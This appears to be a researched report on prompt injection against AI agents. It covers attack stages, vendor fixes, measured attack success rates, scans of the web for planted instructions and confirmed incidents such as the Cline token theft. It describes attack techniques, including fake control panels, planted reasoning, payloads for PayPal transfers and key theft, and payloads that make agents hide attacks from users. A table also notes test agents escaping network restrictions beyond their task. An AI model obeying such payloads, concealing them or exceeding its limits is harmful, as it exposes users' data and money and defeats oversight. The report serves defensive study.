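- privilege escalation, in which a jailbreak overcomes the model's refusals
- reconnaissance of the tools and data available
- persistence
- command and control, in which the attacker sends new orders
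- lateral movement to other users or systems
- the final harm

Brodt and colleagues looked at 36 studies and incidents. They report at least 21 attacks that passed through four or more stages in their abstract, but at least 15 in their introduction. On either count, many attacks give a defender several places to intervene. But they also note that attackers can skip or merge stages, and that an injection may need no jailbreak if it asks for something the model would do anyway. The Copilot attack would have worked without persistence or lateral movement, so a defence against those stages would have limited what happened afterwards but would not have protected the first victim.

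### Symptoms and costs

On the more pessimistic of two readings, patches fix individual flaws but leave their shared cause in place. The model still can't reliably tell whose instructions it is reading, and vendors keep giving it more tools, each of which brings more bugs of the same kind. Marzouk's later work supports this reading. In December 2025 he disclosed more than 30 flaws in AI code editors and their extensions, a collection he named IDEsaster, and 24 of them received CVE numbers. He told The Hacker News that several attack chains had worked on every editor he tested.

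One of those chains added an exit that few people would have thought to list. A file in JSON, a common data format, can include the web address of a description of its structure. An editor may fetch that description automatically, so an agent can leak stolen data just by writing a file with the data in the address. Editors had offered this feature for years before they included agents. Marzouk argues that companies left such features out of their threat models because the features had always seemed safe. If he is right, nobody can list every exit in advance, and the example above should include an unknown number of weaknesses in addition to the 20 known ones.

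Rehberger's explanation is partly cultural. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how an organisation that breaks a safety rule without consequences gradually stops seeing this as a breach. People often apply the phrase to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* applies it to companies that rely more and more on a model's output because nothing terrible has happened yet. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, shares the worry and asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection until it causes serious economic harm.

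Some vendor responses are consistent with slipping standards. When Rehberger reported the Claude Computer Use attack in 2024, Anthropic closed the report as informative because its disclaimer already mentioned the risk, which left customers to protect themselves. Cognition stopped answering questions about Devin. But Anthropic also fixed the Claude Code leak in 11 days, and Amazon fixed the file-search flaw in 12. Willison suspected that companies left most of the unfixed bugs alone because a fix would hurt the product. If so, they may have weighed the trade-off and accepted it, perhaps wrongly, rather than stopped noticing the danger. Showing that standards had slipped would require several years of the same vendors' responses to similar reports, and the evidence here is a few months of one researcher's correspondence.

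Many of these patches work, which supports a more optimistic reading. At the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, Rehberger said that attackers can't get around the fixes just by rewording the payload, according to heise online's *39C3*. Fixes in ordinary software have this advantage over training. Once Claude Code always asks before running a network command, no phrasing will make it skip the request, so an attacker has to find another flaw, which takes time and skill.

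Even a patch that fails can make an attack harder. ZombieAgent got past OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak, but had to send the stolen text one character at a time.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt et al., Schneier on Security, 2026) argues for working on the later steps of an attack. It accepts that current models have no fix for prompt injection and recommends assuming that attackers will get in, then limiting what they can reach, remember and do. Rehberger similarly tells companies to treat the agent as a potential malicious insider and to put every security control after the model's output. Both sides therefore agree that the model can't be relied on to stop prompt injection, but they disagree about whether vendors are building those controls or mostly fixing individual bugs while adding new capabilities to their products. There were examples of both in 2025.

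### What decides it for a particular agent

The optimistic reading holds for an agent if every path to serious harm includes a step that ordinary software can block. In Copilot, that step is the approval request. GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested Copilot's chat extension and found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant model, but he could still trick it reliably. The Stack quotes him as saying that users may eventually need to confirm fewer actions, though for now someone has to watch what the model does. An agent with no such step, like Devin working unsupervised with an open internet connection, depends on the model to refuse injected instructions.

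The agent also must not be able to change the control. The Copilot flaw is the obvious case. Rehberger points out that developers often use several agents on one project and keep their configuration files in the same folder, so an agent that can't loosen its own restrictions might still loosen another's. Checking for this requires looking at everything installed on the developer's machine, which no single vendor can do.

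Fixes also differ in how much they cover. Microsoft's August patch addressed one route to automatic approval, and Marzouk found another by November. A rule that a person must approve any change to any configuration file would have covered both, but it would have interrupted users more often. A broad fix is sometimes too disruptive. If users won't accept a coding agent without internet access, the vendor has to block the routes for outgoing data one by one, and the arithmetic for parallel weaknesses applies.

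An attacker can also keep using a known flaw until the vendor ships a fix and the user installs it. For Claude Code, that took 11 days plus the time needed to install the update. For OpenHands, more than 140 days passed without a reported fix before Rehberger made the attack public. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) argues that vendors need to respond faster now that attackers have AI too.

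As Rehberger found in 2025, Windsurf had two ways to send data out without approval, its web tool and image loading, and a memory that an attacker could write to. Blocking images alone would have changed little. Limiting both the web tool and images to a short list of approved domains would have closed both routes, as long as nobody could rent space on one of those domains.

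## What do measured attack success rates tell us?

The last section used invented probabilities. In real tests, researchers measure the attack success rate (ASR), the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried. The ASR depends on the agent, but also on who attacked it, how many tries they had and what the testers counted as a success, so the same model can have a rate near zero in one test and above 50% in another.

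### One model, several success rates

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, reports that indirect injection succeeded in 0.1%, 9.26% or 56.87% of attempts, depending on the attacker.

The lowest rate comes from fixed attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs a fixed set of 1,804 payloads, which people wrote for its public competitions, against new models in 37 scenarios. Each scenario combines a task for the agent with a harm for the attacker to cause, such as leaking private data. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. The chance of at least one success was 0.7% after 10 attempts and 1.0% after 15.

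The two higher rates come from adaptive attacks by Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which refines its payloads based on how the agent responds. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against Fable 5.1. Of these attempts, 9.26% succeeded. A stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts.

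The table below covers these coding tests and two others. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded. The safeguards are probes that check tool results for planted instructions. The browser test also includes a second check on the agent's tool calls.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
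|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The success rate per attempt matters for an attacker who emails one payload to thousands of strangers, since each inbox offers one try. An attacker who wants a particular company's data and can keep trying needs only one attempt to succeed. Against the stronger Shade, the probes cut successful attempts by more than three-quarters but prevented every success in only two additional scenarios. The probes therefore help a lot against the mass mailer but only a little against an attacker with 200 tries, although an attacker who fails that often is also more likely to get caught.

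The coding rates also depend on which model answered. When Anthropic's classifiers detect a dangerous cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. In the earlier coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or in the 2,826 it answered against the stronger Shade. These results don't show that Fable 5.1 alone is nearly immune, because the classifiers determined which requests it answered. The payloads that looked most like hacking probably went to Opus 4.8, and they may also have been the most effective. Customers get both models, so the combined rate is the relevant one for them.

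Anthropic began counting these substitute answers in September, and the published rate for Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, rose from 0.41% in Anthropic's June card to 9.70% in the September card. Both rates are for adaptive coding attacks with 200 attempts per scenario, and the June figure is as reported by Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency's blog. Opus 4.8 handled 99% of the requests in the later test, but this can't account for the whole rise, since the June card put Opus 4.8's rate at only 2.09%. Something else must have changed, perhaps the attacker or the models' settings.

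### The Gray Swan competition

The payloads in Gray Swan's fixed collection come from competitions in which people try to hijack agents for prize money. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of one that ran for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Results for individual models cover 37 scenarios because they exclude 4 from a trial round.

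A participant saw a conversation between a user and an agent with one gap in the material the agent was about to read, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code file. The participant filled the gap with a payload, and the agent took its next turn. In one scenario, the user asks about urgent emails. The payload is in a marketing email and must make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

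Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used two judges. The "tool judge", an ordinary program, checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. The "prompt judge", a language model, scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always included hiding the attack from the user. A payload had to score above 7 on every criterion. Seven scenarios used only the tool judge, and two used only the prompt judge. Gray Swan based the threshold on experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on this data, so a different threshold might have given noticeably different rates.

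Dziemian and colleagues calculate an overall attack success rate of 3.2% by dividing successes by all attempts. Participants read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted 67,634 attempts. Dividing successes by submissions would give 12.8%.

The concealment rule lowers the rates too, because a harmful action counts only if it also satisfies the prompt judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate, 8.5%. It took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also satisfied the prompt judge. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%. Only 24% of its harmful actions satisfied the prompt judge, so it probably took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Counting every harmful action would roughly double Gemini's rate and quadruple Claude's.

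The threat model favored attackers. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, and Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally surround their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, because a skilled attacker with the same information could probably succeed more often than the average. The attempts include beginners' failures, and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

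Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The second figure is higher because participants made an average of about 324 attempts per scenario, and a single success was enough for a scenario to count. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least one attack succeeded in all 37 scenarios.

Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents that call tools, 3.13% against agents that operate a screen, and 2.51% against coding agents. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more vulnerable when it operated a screen (16.2%) than when it called tools (8.9%), and Opus 4.5 was also weaker on screens. Gray Swan built the coding scenarios from real coding sessions, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the scenarios may resemble the material developers use in safety training. If so, coding agents could be easier to attack when doing less familiar work.

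More capable models weren't reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31, which could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. How a model is trained seems to matter more. Anthropic proposed the competition, and employees of several developers co-wrote the paper, although participants saw only anonymous model names.

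### Attacks that work on many models

Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran each once against all 13 models. The success rate was 53% against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. At least a third of the successes against Opus 4.5 probably came from the 44 attacks that had already beaten it in the competition.

Those 44 attacks worked 44 to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that beat a well-defended model apparently exploit a weakness that most models share, while those that beat a weak model may not need to.

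This makes old or public collections of attacks a poor test of a strong model. Gray Swan published 95 of the Qwen attacks, choosing ones that had failed on every closed model. A developer who tested one of those closed models on the public set would therefore expect an attack success rate near zero, whatever the model's real weaknesses.

The researchers also searched for universal attacks, which work on several models and in several scenarios with only a few words changed. The largest group has 63 payloads, all from one participant. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They present the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, and the model treats the planted text as a system instruction. The other four groups each covered three to eight scenarios. One imitates formal documents that claim to replace the agent's rules, and another puts harmless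 text, such as a job application, before the commands.

Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful was to plant fake reasoning that the model might mistake for its own. It worked in 4.3% of attempts, only slightly above the overall rate of 3.2%. Most of the models had reasoning turned off, so this result may not apply to models that reason before acting.

### Are attempts independent?

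Published results usually don't fit the formula for parallel weaknesses. The formula would convert the success rate for one attempt into the rate for 200 attempts if every attempt had the same chance of success and no attempt affected another.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly gives an attack success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, against an agent operating a graphical interface without safeguards. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of all 200 failing would be 0.822²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷, but all 200 failed in more than a fifth of cases.

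The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose that in two of ten scenarios, half of all attempts succeed, and in the other eight, none do. The average success rate is 10% per attempt. After 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has broken only the two easy ones, or 20% of scenarios, although the formula predicts nearly 100%.

The Opus 4.6 figures fit this pattern. The 78.6% figure matches 11 broken scenarios out of 14, and 14 is the number Anthropic's September card uses to test screen-operating agents. If three scenarios never broke, attacks on the other 11 would need to succeed about 23% of the time on average to produce 17.8% overall. At that rate, 20 attempts would break nearly all of the 11, and the remaining 180 would add very little.

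The table compares the formula with several published results. The prediction assumes that every attempt had the average chance of success.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken, predicted | Scenarios broken, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, competition | 0.5% | about 324 | 80% | 35% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical screen | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
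| Fable 5.1, coding, earlier Shade | 9.26% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78% |
| Sonnet 5, coding, earlier Shade | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 18% |
| Fable 5.1, operating a screen | 0.07% | 200 | 13% | 14% |

Only the last row fits, and it is based on two successful attacks that happened to fall in different scenarios. In the same test, five attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, all in one scenario.

An average can therefore overstate or understate the risk to a particular agent. An attacker may fail 200 times if the agent's work resembles one of the hard scenarios, but may need only two or three attempts if it resembles an easy one.

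Whether an attack succeeds also depends partly on chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, and for the more robust models they report only that at least half worked again. An attacker whose payload fails may sometimes succeed by sending the same text again.

### What 200 failures can rule out

Even if 200 attempts at a scenario all fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1.5%, 200 independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the result therefore rules out only rates above about 1.5%. For other test sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. If the true rate were 1%, an attacker would need about 100 tries on average, which an automated tool can easily make.

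This limit applies only to attackers like the one in the test. In the earlier Shade test of Fable 5.1, all 200 attempts failed in nine of the 40 coding scenarios, so a reader could correctly have put that attacker's success rate in each of the nine below about 1.5%. The stronger Shade, which had better payloads, then succeeded in all but two of the 40 scenarios, including at least seven of those nine.

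Attempts that resemble each other also provide less evidence than their number suggests. In the browser test with safeguards, all 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 failed. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate is probably below 0.3%. But the test made ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios. If all ten attempts at a scenario succeed or fail together, there are only 110 independent observations, and the true rate is probably below 2.7%. Anthropic also generated these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them to get past the safeguards, as a determined attacker would try to do.

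### The newest figures, and why they make no league table

Anthropic's September card compares several models on Gray Swan's fixed payloads. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5. The best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Progress on this benchmark has been quick. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 but with looser safeguards, had the lowest rate yet.

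An outside company, Gray Swan, at least tested these models on the same collection of payloads, but the conditions differed. It tested the Claude models without their probes and reached other companies' models through public services that may have added their own protection. Anthropic leaves out models that participants attacked in the competition that produced the payloads, because such models tend to do worse on them. Qwen 3.8 was not tested on the screen-operating scenarios, which were the hardest for Fable 5.1.

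OpenAI reports robustness scores, where higher is better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October scores for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, indirect attacks succeeded 2.87% of the time. That rate can't be compared with Fable 5.1's rates of 9.26% and 0.1%, because the attacks, tasks and number of tries were different.

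PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark in which any attack has worked against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor is a security vendor and benefits if its attacks look stronger than others'. But if the claim is right, Gemini's clean record on other benchmarks may be partly due to weaker tests.

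None of these figures covers Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Even among models from one developer, the ranking can change when one part of the test changes. The table gives the percentage of attack attempts that succeeded in the two coding tests for four Claude models, all with reasoning turned on.

| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
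|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but far worse against the stronger one. With probes added, Fable 5.1 did best. The scenarios and the number of attempts were the same throughout.

Comparisons between separate studies are worse because the studies define success and count attempts differently. The INFUSE benchmark reported 26.3% for GPT-5, counting any influence on what the agent did as a success. The Gray Swan competition required a particular harmful action, which GPT-5 took in at most about 3% of attempts. Radware's 100% for ShadowLeak is the success rate of a finished payload, which the researchers developed through a series of failures. Gray Swan's rates include every failed draft, so a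 participant who failed 99 times and then succeeded with a payload that always works would have a success rate of 1%.

A published rate is most useful for comparing versions of one system under an unchanged test, as when Anthropic switches the probes on and off. Small differences may still be noise. With reasoning turned off, Sonnet 5 had an attack success rate of 0.20% against the earlier Shade with the probes and 0.15% without them, a difference of about four successes in 8,000 attempts.

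### Successes the user never sees

The ASR counts a successful attack the same whether or not the agent's reply reveals it. Suppose a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March, and a payload in one of the transaction records gets the agent to change the account's password. If the reply mentions the new password along with the March total, the user can still act, but if it gives only the total, they have no reason to suspect anything.

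In *Will the User Ever Know?* (August 2026), Lee, Kim and Lee call the visible case an overt success and the hidden one a covert success. They calculate a rate for each, and the two add up to the ASR. GPT-4o reads the agent's final reply and labels the success overt if the reply reveals the attacker's task or its effects. Lee and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's labels with those of a second model and of human readers.

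They examined 2,087 successful attacks by existing methods, with no defences in place, and looked at what the agent did after following the payload. The agent went back to the user's task before replying in 67.70% of covert successes, and replied straight after the attacker's task in 70.92% of overt ones. They think this is because an agent's final reply tends to summarise whatever it did last. That explanation is incomplete, as roughly three in ten successes of each type didn't fit the pattern.

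To test the explanation, the researchers wrote payloads that also told the agent to return to the user's task. They tested four models on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. Their full method, which also presents the payload as a follow-up from the user, raised the covert rate by 3.79 to 12.01 percentage points over the strongest earlier attack. When they added only the return instruction to other attacks, the covert rate rose by up to 23.71 points. This second result is better evidence than the pattern in the 2,087 successes, because the researchers changed one part of the payload and measured the effect.

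If an attack's overt successes all became covert, the ASR would stay the same, even though the user would lose any chance to reset the password in time. Gray Swan's competition comes closer to measuring covert success, since most of its scenarios required the agent to hide the attack. But both tests are based only on the agent's reply. A user could find a covert attack by reading the full log of tool calls, but these logs are often too long and complicated to check by hand.

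### What automated attackers add

The competition took 464 people and three weeks, so a developer can't organise one every time it changes a model. An automated attacker can make thousands of attempts on each version, and developers can rerun it later to see whether a safeguard helped. The attacker can also find payloads that a fixed collection doesn't contain, as IterInject does by revising failed payloads.

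OpenAI built an automated attacker partly because its latest models score so well on common robustness tests that the tests no longer separate them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes a model trained through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing. OpenAI uses the weaknesses GPT-Red finds to make its models more robust. A low success rate for GPT-Red against a model trained this way would be encouraging, but it could also mean that the model had learned to recognise GPT-Red's typical attacks. Testing the model with an attacker that was not used in its training would be a better check.

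Shade's success rates may instead overstate the risk, because it practised on the same 40 coding scenarios that Anthropic then used for the test. Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive, and notes that a real attacker doesn't know the target deployment and can't usually make 200 attempts unnoticed. Attackers don't know what is in a victim's files and inbox, but they can often practise on their own copy of the product, which gives them some of Shade's advantage.

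Automated attackers don't always beat people. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer screen, Shade, an adaptive automated attacker, succeeded in 0.07% of its attempts. Gray Swan's fixed payloads, which people had written for competitions against other models, succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time in screen-operating scenarios, which implies an average of at least 0.27% per attempt. The two tests used different scenarios, so the results don't prove that the human-written payloads were better, but they do suggest that fixed payloads are still worth testing when an adaptive attacker's success rate is low.

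## How common are injected instructions outside the laboratory?

An attack success rate applies only after an agent has read a payload. Suppose two agents each follow 1% of the planted instructions they encounter. One works only on its company's documents and encounters none in a year. The other answers issues on a popular public repository and encounters 300, so it follows about three. Both agents would get the same score in a test, so their owners also need to know how often hostile text appears in what the agents read. Nobody has measured this for most entry channels. The public web is an exception because anyone can download a copy of much of it.

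### Google's scan of the web

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion pages from the English-speaking web each month. A program first picked out pages with phrases common in known attacks, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

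Most pages that matched a phrase were harmless research papers, blog posts and security articles that quoted payloads to explain them. A simple count of matches would therefore mostly measure how much people write about prompt injection.

Many of the genuine instructions were harmless too. Some were pranks, such as telling an AI assistant to tweet like a bird, and some were meant to add context to AI summaries of the page. Other site owners wanted assistants to promote their business or to stay away. One tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

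Google classed two kinds of instruction as malicious, those for data theft and those for destruction. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes prompts that told an agent to collect IP addresses and credentials and email them to the attacker. Others told it to delete every file on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work. Most of these seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw little use of the data theft techniques that researchers published in 2025.

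The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not report the number of cases, so this could be a rise from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl's monthly snapshots also vary in size, and three months is a short time to establish a trend.

The scan missed most social media because Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawling. It couldn't cover emails or private repositories, and its first stage would have missed payloads with unusual wording.

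### One page in 124,000

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) provide the count that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They found 27,860 matches and, after manual review, confirmed 12,075 as real instructions to AI systems. These were on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would come across such a page roughly every four months.

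The instructions were concentrated on 285 of 24.8 million hosts and were rarer on the most popular sites. Agents don't read pages at random, so their exposure depends on which sites they visit. Site operators added about four-fifths of the instructions themselves, often in technical headers that browsers never display.

The researchers also used two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The table groups the instructions by purpose, and some count under more than one.

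| Purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop the reuse of personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or a system prompt | 13 |

The 13 theft attempts were on ten pages. Even if all ten were in Common Crawl, they would be one in every 120 million of its pages.

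These instructions also worked less often than the laboratory payloads. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Closed commercial models followed the instruction in 5 of 800 runs. Models of all kinds did so more often when given a page as plain text (3.9%) than as the raw server response (0.2%). The raw response preserves signs that text is hidden, but it was sometimes too long for a model to process. The researchers checked only the models' written output, so the results don't show whether an agent with tools would have acted on the instructions.

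These counts are lower bounds because the search covered only known phrases, mostly in English, and because a hostile site can show its payload to AI agents while giving crawlers a clean page.

### Forcepoint's ten payloads

Also in April 2026, the security company Forcepoint published ten payloads from live websites in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Two were written to obtain money. One gave an agent complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and the other directed it to a donation link. Of the rest, one told the agent to provide an API key, one told it to delete what looked like a backup folder, and one sent it to a site's administration page under the pretext of a security check.

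The other five were milder. Two were meant to make an assistant refuse to discuss the page, and one of these suggested that it write a poem about corn instead. Two promoted a website or its author. Sewani thinks the fifth may have been a test of which AI systems were vulnerable.

Some of the ten may not have been attacks on anyone. The payload that asked for an API key also told the AI not to reveal "the flag", which is the usual name for the hidden answer in a security puzzle. Sewani writes that every case ends in a real-world action, but does not identify any agent that followed a payload. Forcepoint sells a product that blocks these pages, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

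Several sites used similar wording, which Sewani takes as a sign of organised tools, though copying could also explain it. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions they collected, but they saw no evidence of coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), which compares the April reports, notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

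*Fooling AI Agents*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes a better example of criminal use. In December 2025, a web page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The scammers had hidden instructions in the page telling an AI advertising reviewer to approve it. They made 24 attempts on that one page, using methods that included invisible characters, encoded text and several languages. Their motive is clear from the scam, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad checker.

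### OX Security's study of components

Skills and MCP servers need separate counts because a scan of web pages doesn't cover them. OX Security, another security vendor, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. The components came from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages, and from collections of MCP servers and skills.

Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile instructions in a tool's description) appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that OX had flagged as suspicious, and in 26% of the flagged skills. These percentages apply only to flagged items. If OX had examined 10,000 skills and flagged 100, 26% would mean 26 skills, or about one in 385 of those examined. Without the number flagged in each group, nobody can work out the chance that a newly installed server or skill is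 hostile.

Code that runs as soon as someone installs or loads the component appeared in 16% of the MCP servers OX flagged but in none of the flagged skills, so a scanner that looked only for such code would have missed all of the flagged skills. OX also found that 82% of the suspicious servers were malicious in the first version it saw, so comparing a new version with an earlier, clean one would not usually help.

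A hostile skill does no harm until an agent loads it. OX counted components, so a skill that nobody installed would count as much as one with thousands of users.

### Which attacks caused real losses?

The clearest confirmed case began with the title of a GitHub issue. The developers of the coding agent Cline had set up Claude Code to sort new issues in their repository. Claude Code ran whenever anyone opened an issue, received the title as part of its prompt and could run shell commands (Willison, 2026). *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) reports that an attacker with a GitHub account could use this setup to steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. The weakness existed from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026.

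Khan, a security researcher, tested the attack on a copy of the repository. The AI Incident Database includes Khan's statement that the tests did not touch the original. But the investigation *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* describes how somebody else noticed the public demonstration before Khan announced it and used the injection to steal Cline's credentials.

In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) reports that an intruder used a stolen token to publish a new version on 17 February. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline had removed the vulnerable issue sorter by then, but the token still worked.

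The altered version stayed up for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads. One developer or automated build can download a package many times, so the headline repeated in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) may overstate the number of machines by counting each download as one. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. OpenClaw is a legitimate product, so the harm was probably much smaller than if the script had installed a password stealer. The only agent that followed planted instructions was Cline's own issue sorter, while users' machines ran an ordinary malicious install script.

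In December 2026, a developer caught Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese cloud provider, sending planted instructions to its customers' agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), ordinary requests through the company's official command-line tool started to fail. Some error responses contained text directing the agent to send back the computer's login name and IP address, the code repository's address and its own instructions. The developer repeated the requests with a separate program and confirmed that the responses came from Alibaba's servers.

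Alibaba acknowledged sending the prompts as a measure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop. The developer's agent supplied none of the data. There is no evidence that any other agent did, and Alibaba hasn't said whether it received any.

Many other supposed examples are researchers' demonstrations, ordinary malware or agents' own mistakes. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) presents demonstrations as real incidents, alongside a coding agent's own mistake. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) summarises a report by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten categories of risk for agents, but that isn't a share of incidents, and the article's opening example, LiteLLM, involved ordinary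 malicious code. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes the headline cases in OWASP's next roundup as malware and agents that went beyond their assigned tasks.

| Case | What happened | Did planted instructions cause a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | A package with a back door had nearly 47,000 downloads in three hours | No, ordinary malicious code |
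| postmark-mcp | After 15 clean versions, an MCP server gained a line of code for stealing data | No, ordinary malicious code |
| Replit | A coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes | No, there was no attacker |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's test agents escaped network restrictions and reached private repositories | No, the agents exceeded their task |
| Amazon Q extension | A pull request added an order to wipe users' files and cloud resources | Planted instructions, but no known deletion |
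| ContextCrush, ForcedLeak and DockerDash | Researchers got assistants to leak data or run commands | No, these were demonstrations |

Much of the news is also about demonstrations. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams published attacks on agents within ten days in July 2026. These demonstrations show more of what an attacker could do, but they don't add to the number of victims.

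### What nobody counts

Calculating how often injections cause losses requires the number of losses and the number of agent sessions in which a loss could have happened. No public source gives the number of sessions, and the known losses include only those that somebody noticed and disclosed.

Companies that run agents could publish data that would help outsiders estimate how often agents encounter planted instructions in ordinary use. Anthropic, for example, could report how often its probes for such instructions raise an alert in customers' sessions, and how often those alerts are false.

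No general rule requires a company to report a prompt injection. Data protection laws may require it to report a loss of personal data, but the public may never learn whether an injection caused the loss.

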